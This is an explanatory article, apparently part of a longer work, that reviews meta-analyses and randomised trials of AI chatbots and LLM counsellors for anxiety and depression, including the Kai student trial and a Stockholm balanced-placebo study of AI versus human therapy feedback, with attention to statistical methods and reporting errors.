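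### The pooled results

A meta-analysis combines trials like these into a weighted average, which should be more precise than any single result. The most important recent meta-analysis for LLM counsellors, published in the *Journal of Medical Internet Research* in November 2026, covers 20 randomised trials of generative AI. Yesil (2026) summarises its results in *Generative AI Fails to Prove Standalone Therapy Value*.

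Other reviews address slightly different questions. Du, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *The Efficacy of Rule-Based Versus Large Language Model-Based Chatbots in Alleviating Symptoms*, pooled the two kinds of chatbot separately. Gong, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Efficacy, User Engagement, and Acceptability of Cognitive Behavioral Therapy–Oriented Psychological Chatbots*, and Yuan, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots for anxiety and depression*, included only CBT chatbots. Huang and colleagues studied depression measured on the PHQ-9, and Shao and colleagues studied university students. In the table, positive numbers favour the chatbot.

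| Review | Trials | Depression (95% interval) | Anxiety (95% interval) | Reviewers' view of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Du and colleagues, December 2025 | 15 in all | Rule-based: 0.27 (0.02 to 0.51); LLM: 0.41 (−0.73 to 1.55) | Rule-based: 0.15 (−0.07 to 0.37); LLM: 0.71 (−0.33 to 1.76) | No robust evidence for LLM chatbots |
| Gong and colleagues, May 2026 | 29 | 0.55 (0.40 to 0.70) | 0.26 (0.14 to 0.37) | Low to very low certainty, largely because of high risk of bias |
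| Huang and colleagues, June 2026 | 11 | 0.46 (−0.10 to 1.02) | Not pooled | 7 trials at low risk of bias, 4 with some concerns; very low certainty |
| Shao and colleagues, October 2026 | 3 for depression, 4 for anxiety | 0.41 (0.27 to 0.56) | 0.44 (0.27 to 0.60) | Low certainty |
| Yuan and colleagues, November 2026 | 10 | 0.40 (0.17 to 0.62) | 0.03 (−0.09 to 0.15) | Few trials, inconsistent results |
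| Review summarised by Yesil, November 2026 | 20 | 0.21 (0.02 to 0.41) | 0.14 (−0.02 to 0.31) | 14 trials at high risk of bias, 4 with some concerns, 2 at low risk; low to very low certainty |

The estimates for depression run from 0.21 to 0.55. If the standard deviation is 5 points, that is between 1 and 3 points on the PHQ-9. Most of the estimates for anxiety are smaller. The November review's estimate of 0.21 is just below the 0.24 that Plessen and colleagues treat as the smallest worthwhile effect of therapy. It also isn't clear that the review's estimate differs from zero.

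### How the 0.21 loses significance

The interval in the table, from 0.02 to 0.41, comes from the review's standard analysis. When the reviewers recalculated it with the Hartung-Knapp-Sidik-Jonkman method, it widened to −0.04 to 0.46. The average stayed at 0.21 but was no longer statistically significant.

Both calculations start from the assumption that the true effect differs from trial to trial, as it would if some chatbots were better than others. The analysis estimates the variance of these true effects, called τ² (tau squared), and gives each trial a weight:

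weight = 1 / (variance of the trial's own sampling error + τ²)

Large trials have less sampling error and so count for more. The pooled effect is the weighted average of all the trials. In the standard method, its standard error (the typical size of its error) depends only on the weights:

standard error = 1 / √(sum of the weights)

The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the average. The November review's standard error must have been about 0.10, since each end of its interval is roughly 1.96 × 0.10 from the average of 0.21.

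This formula treats τ² as if the reviewers knew it exactly, when in fact they estimated it from the same trials. With few trials, or trials of very unequal size, the estimate can be far off and the interval too narrow. The Hartung-Knapp-Sidik-Jonkman method makes two changes. It checks how widely the trial results actually scatter around the average, and multiplies the standard error by √q, where

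q = sum of [weight × (trial's effect − pooled effect)²] / (number of trials − 1)

If the results scatter about as much as expected from their weights, q is close to 1 and the standard error barely changes. If they scatter more, the standard error grows. The method also replaces 1.96 with a larger number from the t distribution (2.09 for 20 trials) to account for the uncertainty of estimating the spread from limited data.

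If all 20 trials contributed to the depression result, the t distribution alone would widen the interval only slightly, leaving its lower end just above zero. The published interval implies that the standard error also rose, from 0.10 to about 0.12, which puts the lower end at 0.21 − 2.09 × 0.12, or about −0.04.

Using the t distribution makes more difference when there are fewer trials. *Effects of Mental Health Interventions on Depressive Symptoms, Anxiety, and Sleep Quality*, a meta-analysis of treatments for students, pooled five trials and found an average reduction in anxiety of about 2 points on the GAD-7. The reduction was 2.24 standard errors from zero, which would be significant under the usual threshold of 1.96. With five trials, the threshold under the t distribution is 2.78, so the result was not significant.

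The wider interval still includes effects up to 0.46, which would be a worthwhile benefit, so it doesn't show that LLM counsellors have no effect. But the November result is significant only under the more optimistic of two reasonable calculations. Gong and colleagues used the stricter method and still found a significant effect on depression, so the method alone doesn't explain why reviewers reach different conclusions.

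### What a prediction interval adds

A confidence interval describes the uncertainty in the average effect. A clinic introducing a particular chatbot needs to know how far the effect on its own patients could differ from that average. Reviews often report I², the percentage of the variation between trial results that chance does not explain. It was 63% for depression in the November review. But I² is a proportion, so the clinic can't tell from it how many points better or worse its own results might be.

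A prediction interval does, because it gives the range in which the true effect in a new, comparable setting would probably fall:

prediction interval = pooled effect ± t × √(τ² + standard error²)

Huang and colleagues report an average effect of 0.46 with a prediction interval from −0.58 to 1.50, which implies that τ, the standard deviation of the true effects, is about 0.4. One clinic could therefore see a very large benefit while patients at another do worse than they would have without the chatbot. More trials would make the average more precise, but effects would still vary because chatbots and patients differ. Even with an unlimited number of trials, a τ of 0.4 would leave a prediction interval from roughly −0.3 to 1.2.

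In the review by Gong and colleagues, CBT chatbots reduced depression on average across the trials so far, and the confidence interval for that average effect, 0.40 to 0.70, is clearly above zero. The prediction interval, which estimates the range of effects in a new trial, is −0.13 to 1.23, so a CBT chatbot may still not help in the next trial.

The interval from Huang and colleagues is probably too wide because they entered the 2017 Woebot trial with an effect of 3.30, whereas the original paper reported 0.44. The two groups in that trial finished 2.6 PHQ-9 points apart, so an effect of 3.30 would require a standard deviation of about 0.8 points, which is implausibly small on a 27-point scale. The reviewers most likely used standard errors as if they were standard deviations. A standard error is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of people, so with about 28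 people per group, a standard error of 0.8 corresponds to an ordinary standard deviation of about 4.2. Without this trial, I² falls from 87% to 60%. Shao and colleagues specifically ruled out substituting standard errors for standard deviations, and they did not pool the Woebot trial.

Huang and colleagues also report a P value of .01 for their average. That value cannot be right, because their confidence interval includes zero and implies a P value of about .10.

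### Why the reviews disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from which trials the reviewers included. Gong and colleagues and Yuan and colleagues both reviewed CBT chatbots and searched Chinese and English databases, but one team found 29 eligible trials and the other 10. Yuan and colleagues excluded pilot studies. Gong and colleagues required participants to have at least mild symptoms, and they criticise an earlier review for including two trials without such a requirement, one of new mothers in the United States and one of young adults in Malawi. Participants in those trials did not have to be anxious or depressed at the start, and people who are well have little room to improve. Yuan and colleagues include both trials, which supply 639 of their 1,301 participants.

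Yuan and colleagues also pooled trials with different controls. Five control groups got a book, three were on waiting lists and two had usual care, so the pooled effect of 0.40 does not estimate the advantage over any one of these. Shao and colleagues kept the stronger controls separate. Their pooled effect of 0.41 for depression comes from three comparisons with waiting lists, while the two trials against ELIZA found no advantage.

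Gong and colleagues may have found the largest effect partly because of how they calculated it. They compared how much each group had changed since the start. Where a trial did not report the standard deviation of those changes, they estimated it by assuming that depression scores before and after treatment correlate at 0.85. At that correlation, the standard deviation of the changes is only 0.55 times that of the scores. If this were true of every trial, their pooled effect for depression, also 0.55, would shrink to about 0.30 when divided by the standard deviation of final scores. For anxiety they assumed a correlation of 0.67, and the same conversion reduces the effect from 0.26 to 0.21. Some of the apparent difference between depression and anxiety could therefore come from the different correlations they assumed.

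Small trials are another problem, because one with an unremarkable result may never be published, while one that finds a large effect by chance probably will be. Seven of the ten trials in the review by Yuan and colleagues analysed fewer than 100 people. Huang and colleagues found signs of this publication pattern and applied trim-and-fill, which estimates how many trials with unfavourable results are missing and adds imaginary ones to balance the set. Adding three cut their average from 0.46 to 0.13. That correction may be too severe, since the inflated Woebot figure would make the set look lopsided even if every trial had been published.

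Reviewers also judge bias differently, so a trial's rating may depend more on who reviewed it than on the trial itself. The November review rated 14 of its 20 trials at high risk of bias, while Huang and colleagues rated none of their 11 at high risk. They rated every trial at low risk for outcome measurement, even though participants generally knew which treatment they had and scored their own symptoms. They also rated a Korean study of Woebot at low risk overall, although its control group began with ten people and only three had final scores.

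### Do LLM counsellors do better than rule-based chatbots?

In the review by Du and colleagues, the average effects are larger for LLM chatbots than for rule-based ones, at 0.41 against 0.27 for depression and 0.71 against 0.15 for anxiety. An LLM advantage is plausible, since LLMs aren't limited to stored replies, but their interval for depression runs from −0.73 to 1.55, which is compatible with their being much better or much worse than rule-based chatbots. The November review, which included more LLM trials, found an effect of only 0.21 for depression, slightly below the rule-based figure from Du and colleagues.

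These comparisons are between different trials, and Shao and colleagues point out that the type of chatbot is confounded with the year, the country, the kind of therapy and the control group. A newer LLM counsellor tested against a waiting list could easily look better than an older script tested against a book, even if the two were equally helpful. The reviews also classify some chatbots differently. Yuan and colleagues list XiaoE, a Chinese CBT chatbot, as generative and XiaoNan as one that retrieves stored replies. Shao and colleagues describe both as CBT chatbots built with Rasa, a toolkit best known for scripted dialogue.

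According to Yesil, the November review found that generative chatbots held users' interest better than rule-based ones and seemed more empathetic. They had no advantage over other conversational programs in therapeutic alliance (the patient's bond with the therapist and their agreement on goals). Yesil argues that health systems risk paying extra for language models when simpler rule-based platforms achieve equivalent results. But the evidence supports neither equivalence nor superiority. To establish either, researchers would have to randomise patients to an LLM counsellor or a rule-based chatbot that teaches the same therapy, and enrol enough to detect a difference of a point or two on the PHQ-9.

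## Trials against human-delivered treatment

To find out whether a chatbot does as well as a therapist, researchers have to randomise people between the two. Few have done so, and what their results mean depends on the human treatment they chose. Matching an experienced therapist who gives weekly individual sessions would be impressive, but even a useless chatbot would match a human treatment that doesn't work. A good trial therefore includes a third group that gets no treatment, so readers can check whether the human treatment helped these patients. A chatbot that people use every day could also do better than weekly sessions simply because people spend more time on it.

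### A computer, a therapist and a waiting list in 1990

Researchers used this three-group design long before language models. *Computer-Administered Cognitive-Behavioral Therapy for Depression* (Selmi et al., 1990) randomly assigned 36 volunteers with depression to six sessions of CBT from a computer program, six sessions of CBT from a therapist, or a waiting list. The program took patients through prewritten material on a screen, much as rule-based chatbots do now. After treatment, and again two months later, both treated groups had improved significantly more than the waiting-list group and did not differ significantly from each other.

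The therapists in this trial clearly helped, so matching their results would have been evidence that the program helped too. But with only about 12 people in each group, the 95% confidence interval around any difference between the program and the therapists extends about 0.8 standard deviations in each direction, which is as large as the average effect of therapy in the trials pooled by Cuijpers and colleagues. The program may therefore have been as good as a therapist or much worse.

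### The Kai trial

The largest trial of a chatbot against a human treatment took place in Israel in 2025. Researchers randomly assigned 336 university students to a chatbot called Kai, 331 to face-to-face group therapy and 328 to a waiting list, for 12 weeks. *Efficacy of a Conversational AI Agent for Psychiatric Symptoms* (Shoshani, Gurfinkel and colleagues, April 2026) reports the main results. *Attachment, loneliness, and social support as moderators of conversational AI–based mental health* (Shoshani, Gurfinkel and colleagues, July 2026) gives the average scores and describes the treatments more fully.

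The students had signs of anxiety or depression on a four-question screening test, and none was in psychotherapy or taking psychiatric medication. Their symptoms were mostly mild. They averaged 7.9 on the PHQ-9 and 7.4 on the GAD-7, and only about a third scored 10 or more on either.

Kai is an LLM counsellor that works in WhatsApp or iMessage. It combines open conversation with exercises from CBT and several related therapies, sends morning and evening check-ins, and retains information from earlier conversations. Licensed clinicians review messages that its software flags as signs of danger. The researchers encouraged students to use it at least three times a week.

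In the group therapy, a licensed clinical psychologist met with about 20 students for 90 minutes a week. The sessions covered much the same methods as Kai, along with open discussion. The psychologists delivered more than 90% of the planned content, according to checklists they filled in.

The two treatments took students about the same amount of time. Kai users averaged 82 minutes a week, or about 16 hours over the 12 weeks. Students in group therapy attended an average of 10.3 sessions, or about 15 hours. However, Kai users had that time to themselves, while students in a group of 20 could speak for an average of at most four and a half minutes each per session.

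| Average score | Start | 12 weeks | 3 months later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anxiety (GAD-7), Kai | 7.22 | 6.31 | 6.18 |
| Anxiety, group therapy | 7.47 | 8.65 | 8.53 |
| Anxiety, waiting list | 7.50 | 8.66 | 8.78 |
| Depression (PHQ-9), Kai | 7.64 | 6.72 | 6.52 |
| Depression, group therapy | 8.15 | 7.88 | 8.04 |
| Depression, waiting list | 7.91 | 8.90 | 8.75 |

### Beating a treatment that did not help

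On anxiety, Kai did better than group therapy by 2.10 points (95% confidence interval 1.60 to 2.59), the result most of the headlines are based on. But Kai's advantage over no treatment (the waiting list) was almost identical, at 2.08 points, because group therapy had no measurable effect on anxiety. Students in group therapy got worse by 1.18 points and students on the waiting list by 1.16.

More than half of Kai's advantage came from the other students getting worse. Kai users improved by only 0.91 points, slightly less than the 1 to 2 points that patients notice, according to Kounali and colleagues. Amandeep Jutla, a psychiatrist at Columbia University, told The Washington Times (2026) that it wasn't clear whether the students actually felt less depressed or anxious. His doubt is fair about the average Kai user's change since the start. It is a weaker criticism of the difference between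 groups, because 2 points is enough to notice and preventing a decline is a real benefit. Dividing that difference by the standard deviation of final scores gives an effect size of about 0.43 against the waiting list, in line with the better results for chatbots in the pooled reviews.

The recovery figures look more dramatic. Of the 92 Kai users who started at 10 or more on the GAD-7, 52 (57%) were below 10 after 12 weeks, compared with 10 of 96 in group therapy (10%) and 8 of 110 on the waiting list (7%). In its press release, *Therapy at your fingertips*, Reichman University, where Shoshani works, described the equivalent figure from the April paper as students moving into "the healthy range". But a student who went from 10 to 9 would count as recovered, even though a score of 9 still indicates mild anxiety.

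Human-delivered group therapy did help with depression. Students who received it scored 1.25 points better than those on the waiting list (confidence interval 0.61 to 1.90), and Kai users scored 1.91 points better (1.26 to 2.55). Kai's advantage over group therapy was 0.65 points (0.01 to 1.30). This difference (P = .046) was not significant, because the researchers had lowered their threshold to P = .01 to account for testing five outcomes. Three months later the difference was 0.86 points, which was also not significant.

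These figures are the trial's best evidence on how a chatbot compares with a human treatment. Kai was probably not appreciably worse for depression than group therapy, since even the least favourable end of the three-month interval puts it only 0.18 points behind. But group therapy was a weak standard in this trial. It beat the waiting list by about 0.23 standard deviations, compared with 0.95 in the waiting-list trials of human-supported therapy that Cuijpers and colleagues pooled. Part of that gap may be due to the students' mild symptoms, which left less room for improvement. After three months, group therapy was no longer significantly better than the waiting list, which was still untreated.

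The three groups also became more similar in the proportion of students who dropped below the clinical threshold for depression. At 12 weeks, it was 46% with Kai, 26% in group therapy and 14% on the waiting list. At follow-up, among students who still responded, it was 51%, 38% and 37%, and the differences were no longer significant. Symptoms of post-traumatic stress did not differ between the three groups at either point.

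Kai's effect on anxiety varied with loneliness, as the researchers had predicted. Kai users did 2.9 points better than the comparison students among the loneliest students and 1.1 points better among the least lonely. Group therapy's advantage over the waiting list was also larger for lonelier students, so the pattern may have less to do with chatbots than with how badly lonely students did without treatment.

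### Why the groups may have failed

A group of 20 is large for therapy, and the psychologists had to fit relaxation, mindfulness, gratitude exercises, assertiveness, cognitive restructuring and open discussion into 12 sessions. Shoshani and colleagues do not list exposure, the central CBT exercise for anxiety, among the core elements. They acknowledge that the programme was brief, that Kai tailored its content to each user while the groups followed a shared agenda, and that longer or more intensive groups might have had different results. The trial cannot separate the effect of replacing a human with a chatbot from the effect of replacing a shared weekly meeting with individual help at any hour.

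The trial also overlapped with the war between Israel and Iran from 13 to 24 June 2025, when Iranian missiles hit Israeli cities. Based on the dates in the April paper, the first students would have finished their 12 weeks around 24 June and the last around the end of July, so the war fell within everyone's treatment. Israel had also been fighting in Gaza since before the trial began. The fighting may be why students on the waiting list got worse, when people on waiting lists usually improve a little.

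All three trial groups lived through the same war, so the war alone cannot explain why Kai users did better. But it could have made group therapy less useful. Israeli authorities closed universities and restricted gatherings during the fighting, while students could still message a chatbot from a shelter. In the HCPLive interview *Conversational AI for Anxiety Matches Group Therapy Outcomes, With Anat Shoshani, PhD*, Shoshani suggested that a weekly group may not have been enough for some students under prolonged stress. Attendance was high over the whole course, so any interruption was probably short, but the researchers do not describe how the therapy groups met during the war. Kai's advantage over group therapy could have been smaller in peacetime.

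Shoshani also told HCPLive that she would not describe the result as AI being "better than therapy". Some coverage was less careful. The Washington Times reported that students who used Kai had better outcomes for depression than those in group therapy, although that difference was not significant by the trial's own standard. Psychiatric News' *Conversational AI May Help Reduce Anxiety in Young Adults* opened by reporting that distressed students responded better to the chatbot than to in-person group therapy. *Conversational AI shows promise in easing symptoms of anxiety and depression* (Dolan, 2026) supplied the missing detail that group therapy did not differ significantly from the waiting list on anxiety.

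### Two papers, one trial

The April and July papers almost certainly describe the same trial, although the first covers 995 students and the second 977. They have the same eight authors, three groups and average age, and nearly the same results. ReachMD's *Conversational AI Agent Eases Psychiatric Symptoms In Randomized Trial* (2026), which summarises the April paper, gives Kai users' average weekly use as 1,645 words and 83.1 minutes. The July figures are 1,643 words and 82.1 minutes. The trial protocol, Reichman University's *Effectiveness of Kai AI Companion for Student Wellbeing* (2025), describes only one experiment with group therapy, planned for 984 students.

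In the July paper, Shoshani and colleagues neither cite the April paper nor explain why the April paper has 18 more students. They present both totals as the number randomised. The recovery rates also differ. HCPLive gives the April rate for anxiety in group therapy as 14.4%, while the July rate is 10 of 96, or 10.4%. The April paper included only seven more students in that group, and adding some or all of them to the July figures can't produce exactly 14.4%, however many of them recovered. The researchers must have changed something else, such as how they selected students or processed their scores. The average differences barely changed, so this doesn't overturn the main result, but anyone pooling chatbot trials should count the two papers as one trial.

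It is also unclear how many students completed the questionnaires at 12 weeks. The July paper reports the same group sizes at the start and at 12 weeks (329, 324 and 324). Yet 39% of Kai users had stopped using the chatbot by then, and three months later 348 of the 977 students did not respond. Every student may have answered at 12 weeks, since they received academic credit for taking part, or the researchers may have filled in missing scores. Their protocol called for multiple imputation, which predicts each missing score several times from a person's other data and accounts for the uncertainty of those predictions in the result. The July paper mentions neither missing answers at 12 weeks nor imputation. The April paper's summary states that the analyses followed the intention-to-treat principle, but not how the researchers handled missing scores.

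At follow-up, 64 to 65% of the students in each group responded. These similar rates make a large bias less likely, but the students who stopped answering could still have differed between groups.

Shoshani and colleagues describe the trial as preregistered, but they registered it after it had begun. The ISRCTN registry entry, *Testing an AI emotional support companion for university students' psychological wellbeing* (2025), is dated 12 May, while the April paper gives a start date of 1 April and the July paper 10 April. With either start date, nobody had finished treatment when the trial was registered, so the researchers could not have chosen their hypotheses to fit the final scores. The entry also lists substance use as a primary outcome, but neither paper reports it as an outcome.

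According to the registry entry, the investigators initiated and funded the study without external financial support. But Shoshani is also chief psychologist at Kai.ai, the company behind the chatbot, and Reichman University's press release describes the trial as a collaboration with its platform. An assistant with no ties to the company carried out the randomisation, and the data analysts did not know which group was which. Those safeguards cannot prevent a company from testing its product against a weak alternative, and the choice of alternative, whatever the motive, largely determined the headline result.

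### Student counsellors posing as AI

Patients may expect different things from a chatbot than from a human therapist, which makes the two harder to compare. In Guangzhou, China, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Versus Human-Delivered Online Cognitive Behavioral Therapy for Anxiety Symptoms*, tried to remove this problem by telling everyone in treatment that their therapist was an AI, although half of them had a human therapist.

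The 2024 trial enrolled 90 people aged 18 to 27 with at least mild anxiety. Thirty used a chatbot built on GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model that was already old at the time. Thirty exchanged messages with one of ten psychology and psychiatry undergraduates, whom the researchers chose from 30 candidates after three months of training. The other 30 got no treatment. Both treatments were two one-hour text sessions a week for four weeks. Users could not reach the chatbot at other times, so both treatments offered the same amount of contact.

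A professional with more than ten years' experience supervised the students, who were not qualified therapists and had to write replies that would pass for a machine's. Some participants found the replies slow or mechanical, which the researchers attribute partly to this pretence. The design kept expectations equal but made the human counsellors less like ordinary ones. The disguise seems to have worked, since nobody in the human group spontaneously voiced a suspicion that a person was replying.

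GAD-7 scores fell by 3.57 points with the student counsellors and 1.94 points with the chatbot, and both reductions were statistically significant within their groups. The chatbot group improved in the first two weeks and then levelled off, while the student counsellors' group kept improving. In the intention-to-treat analysis, however, neither treatment was significantly better than no treatment after four weeks (P = .091 for the student counsellors and .227 for the chatbot).

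When the researchers excluded the three dropouts, the group treated by student counsellors did improve significantly more than the group given no treatment (P = .009). The counselled group's average improvement rose from 3.57 to 3.96 points, as it would if all three dropouts were in that group and the main analysis had counted them as unchanged. This result depends too heavily on three people to show that the student counsellors worked.

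The trial doesn't show that the human counsellors or the chatbot were useless. If GAD-7 scores had a standard deviation of 4 points, a comparison between two groups of 30 would have a margin of error of about 2 points in each direction. The researchers explain why the chatbot did worse than the counsellors, but their main tests compare each treatment with no treatment. A larger fall in one group's scores does not by itself establish a difference between the two treatments.

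Participants reported benefiting more from the student counsellors, who scored 63.7 on a 15-question scale of perceived benefit, compared with 54.0 for the chatbot. Both groups believed they were talking to an AI, so prejudice against machines cannot explain the gap. The conversations themselves must have differed, and in interviews participants described the chatbot as formulaic and less able to understand emotions.

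Huang, Wu and colleagues call the study exploratory. They selected this anxious sample afterwards from a larger registered project. They state that they set the selection criteria in April 2024, after that project had finished collecting data, but they also report that the trial ran from August to October 2024, so at least one of these dates is probably wrong.

### A nurse hotline in Hong Kong

Chen, Lam and colleagues (2025), in *Comparison of an AI Chatbot With a Nurse Hotline*, tested an intervention much briefer than therapy. During the COVID-19 pandemic, they recruited 124 parents through Hong Kong schools and randomly assigned half to a chatbot and half to a telephone line staffed by nurses. Both answered health questions, and the chatbot drew on a database about vaccination and government rules. The parents did not have to be distressed to take part, and they averaged about 5 on the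 PHQ-9 and between 4 and 5 on the GAD-7.

Parents filled in the questionnaires before the contact and immediately afterwards. Depression scores fell by 1.5 points in the chatbot group and 0.7 in the nurse group. Anxiety scores fell by 1.3 points in the chatbot group and 0.3 in the nurse group. Neither difference between the groups was significant (P = .38 for depression and P = .19 for anxiety).

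These changes are hard to interpret because both questionnaires cover the past two weeks, which a single conversation cannot change. A parent who feels calmer after getting an answer may remember those weeks more favorably, or may answer differently the second time. The trial had no untreated group, so its results cannot distinguish these possibilities from a benefit.

All 21 people who did not complete the study were in the nurse group, a third of its members, and the researchers analysed only those who finished. This would make the nurses' results look too good if the missing parents were the ones the nurses had helped least, and too poor if those parents felt fine and saw no need to answer.

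Chen and colleagues found no significant difference when they compared the chatbot directly with nurses. After adjustment for starting scores, the difference in depression was 0.9 points in the chatbot's favour, with a 95% interval from about 2.2 points in its favour to 0.4 in the nurses'. These results do not establish the paper's conclusions that the chatbot was as effective as the nurses and that it showed potential to reduce short-term anxiety and depression compared with them. The second conclusion rests on improvement being significant in the chatbot group but not in the nurse group, but the chatbot group had about 50% more people, which makes any given change easier to detect.

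### Psychotherapists in Ukraine and CBT groups for young people

A Ukrainian trial used a more demanding comparison. Spytska (2025), in *The use of artificial intelligence in psychotherapy*, randomly assigned 104 women with anxiety disorders, living in active war zones, to daily support from a chatbot called Friend or to three 60-minute psychotherapy sessions a week, far more than most patients receive.

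Anxiety fell in both groups, but more with therapists. On the clinician-scored Hamilton scale, it dropped by 45% with psychotherapy and 30% with the chatbot. On the Beck Anxiety Inventory, which patients fill in themselves, it dropped by 50% and 35%. The trial had no untreated group, so these figures show only the change within each group. But the groups were randomised, and the 15-percentage-point gaps between them suggest that three hours a week with a therapist helped these women more than the chatbot did. They don't show whether one hour a week would have done so.

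Woebot, the rule-based chatbot that Fitzpatrick and colleagues compared with an ebook, has also been tested against a human-delivered treatment. *Digital Conversational Agents for the Mental Health of Treatment-Seeking Youth*, a review of studies of young people, describes a randomised trial in which four weeks of Woebot were "noninferior" to a clinician-led CBT group in reducing depression. To show non-inferiority, researchers choose the largest shortfall they would accept before the trial begins, then check afterwards that the whole confidence interval for the difference stays within it. According to the review, the trial reported neither an effect size nor significance testing. Similar average changes in the two groups are encouraging, but without an interval and a margin they cannot establish that Woebot was no worse.

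### How strong the human comparison was

The table leaves out the Stockholm trial by Hlynsson, Andersson and Carlbring, which compared AI and human feedback within the same online CBT course instead of comparing a chatbot with a complete human treatment.

| Trial | Human treatment | Contact with chatbot and human | Did the human treatment beat no treatment? | Chatbot compared with human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
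| Selmi and colleagues, 36 adults | Individual CBT from a therapist | Six sessions each | Yes | No significant difference, but a very wide margin of error |
| Kai, 995 students | Groups of about 20 led by a clinical psychologist | About 16 hours of chat; about 15 hours of group sessions | Not for anxiety; yes for depression, by 1.25 points | Better for anxiety; no significant difference for depression |
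| Guangzhou, 90 young adults | Trained undergraduates posing as AI | Eight hours each | Not significantly | Smaller improvement within the chatbot group |
| Hong Kong, 124 parents | Nurses on a hotline | One brief contact each | No untreated group | No significant difference |
| Ukraine, 104 women | Psychotherapists | Daily chat; three hours of therapy a week | No untreated group | Less improvement with the chatbot |
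| Woebot, young people | CBT group led by a clinician | Four weeks of Woebot; hours of group therapy not given | Not reported in the review | Described as non-inferior, with no effect size |

Only two of these six trials, by Selmi and colleagues and by Spytska, compared a program with individual treatment from qualified therapists. Only the Selmi trial also had an untreated group, but it had 36 participants and took place decades before the first LLM counsellor.

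The Kai researchers planned a second experiment that would help fill this gap. Under their protocol, 164 students would get Kai, weekly individual sessions at the university's counselling service, or a place on a waiting list. Neither of the 2026 papers includes the results. With about 55 students in each group and a standard deviation of 5 points on the PHQ-9, the margin of error for the difference between two groups would be nearly 2 points. The trial could therefore show whether the counsellors helped by a typical amount, but a chatbot that was one point worse than the counsellors could easily look just as good.

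## A trial that separated the true author of feedback from the stated one

If a chatbot does worse than a therapist in an open comparison, its replies may be poorer, or patients may have expected less from a machine and improved less as a result. The student counsellors in Guangzhou avoided this problem by posing as an AI, but because all participants were told they were talking to an AI, that trial could not show how much being told this affected the results.

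Expectations can matter a lot in social anxiety. *Expectancy effects on serotonin and dopamine transporters during SSRI treatment* describes an experiment in which 27 patients took the same antidepressant, escitalopram. The researchers told 14 of them the truth and told the other 13 that they were taking a different drug, which had similar side effects but would not relieve their symptoms. Hlynsson and colleagues cite a trial with this design in which the response rate among misinformed patients was less than a third of the rate among correctly informed patients.

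A balanced-placebo design separates the effect of a treatment from the effect of its label by varying both. Half the participants get the treatment and half get something else, and within each half, some hear the truth about what they got and others the opposite. Fuhr and Werle used this design in *Mental Training for Better Achievement* (2018), with 103 people who listened to either a 20-minute mental training or a philosophy lecture. The Stockholm trial by Hlynsson, Andersson and Carlbring, published in October 2026, applied the same idea to the written feedback in an online CBT course.

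### Six groups

The 263 participants were Swedish adults with social anxiety, who averaged 40.5 on the Social Phobia Inventory (SPIN) at the start. Four of the six groups took the nine-week course with feedback on their homework about once a week. A fifth group worked through the same nine modules alone, and a sixth was put on a waiting list. At the end, participants in the feedback groups rated whether they thought an AI or a human had written their feedback, from 0 (certainly an AI) to 100 (certainly a human).

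| True author | Stated author | People | Average belief at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | AI | 44 | 22.3 |
| AI | Human | 44 | 34.8 |
| Human | AI | 43 | 30.4 |
| Human | Human | 45 | 58.3 |
| No feedback (self-help) | – | 44 | – |
| Waiting list | – | 43 | – |

To measure the effect of the true author, the researchers compared the 88 people who got AI feedback with the 88 who got human feedback. About half of each group was told that an AI wrote the feedback, so the label could not favour either group. To measure the effect of the label, the researchers compared everyone who was told "AI" with everyone who was told "human".

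Thirteen therapists wrote the human feedback. Three were licensed psychologists and ten were psychology students in their final semester of clinical training, although the project's public page, Stockholm University's *The CHAI Study*, said feedback would come from "a licensed therapist" or an AI. The therapists knew that some of their patients would think an AI had written the messages, but not which patients. Unlike the Guangzhou counsellors, they did not have to imitate a machine.

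The AI feedback came from a general language model that the researchers had not trained on data from the study. *AI fick patienter med social ångest att må bättre*, a Swedish news article (Delaryd, 2026), reports that the researchers gave the model the self-help book behind the course and written instructions based on their earlier research into therapist feedback. The model received each participant's homework but not their name, age or gender. The trial's registry entry, *Can artificial intelligence provide effective feedback in online therapy for social anxiety?* (ISRCTN, 2026), describes a more elaborate system of several AI agents that also used weekly SPIN scores and earlier messages, so it is unclear how much information the model had about each patient.

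The researchers used OpenAI's o4 for the first weeks and GPT-5.1 after that. They don't report separate results, so their estimate is an average over both models. A clinic adopting the method now would probably use a newer model than either.

A licensed psychologist read every AI message before it went out and never changed one, so patients in the AI groups read exactly what the model had written. But the psychologist could have stopped a harmful message, so the trial does not show how safe the feedback would be without that check. The researchers do not report how long the check took, so it is unclear how much of a therapist's usual 20 minutes per patient the AI would save.

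### Deception with consent

The Swedish Ethical Review Authority approved the deception, and participants agreed to it in advance. The information sheet they read before signing up, Iterapi's *Forskningspersonsinformation för forskningsstudien*, described all six groups and warned that 33% of participants would get misleading information about who wrote their feedback. Since only 66% would get feedback, participants could work out that the stated author would be wrong half the time, so they had no logical reason to believe it.

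The sheet also promised that everyone would learn the true author after six months, but the researchers offered to reveal it as soon as the nine weeks were over. About one in five participants wanted to know. They will know who wrote their feedback when they answer the questionnaires three and six months after treatment, so the follow-up will be a weaker test of belief.

The label did shift beliefs. Participants who were told "human" gave an average rating of 46.5, compared with 26.5 for those who were told "AI". But people who got AI feedback under a human name still leaned towards thinking it came from an AI. The only group that leaned towards a human was the one that had a human therapist and was told so, with an average of just 58.3. Individual ratings varied widely, so some participants probably believed the label. Per Carlbring, who led the study, said in Stockholm University's *AI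 or human?* (2026) that some recipients of AI feedback wrote back that the therapist had chosen the right profession.

Only 92 of the 176 people in the feedback groups gave a rating, and they did so after treatment. Improving a lot may have led some of them to credit a human, so the ratings are an imperfect guide to what people believed during treatment.

### Low expectations, similar results

Before randomisation, 349 people rated how credible the treatment seemed and how much they expected it to help, once imagining that a human wrote the feedback and once imagining that an AI did. The average score was 35.0 for the human version and 30.0 for the AI version, a difference of 0.72 standard deviations. About 74% rated the human version higher and 14% rated the AI version higher.

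The stated author had no detectable effect on social anxiety. Participants told that an AI wrote their feedback finished 0.73 SPIN points better off than those told that a human did, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.5 points better to 4.1 points worse. The label also did not detectably change how participants rated their relationship with whoever was writing.

The researchers also tested whether AI feedback suffers more from an AI label than human feedback does. Statisticians call this an interaction, and here it is a difference between two differences:

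(AI feedback labelled AI − AI feedback labelled human) − (human feedback labelled AI − human feedback labelled human)

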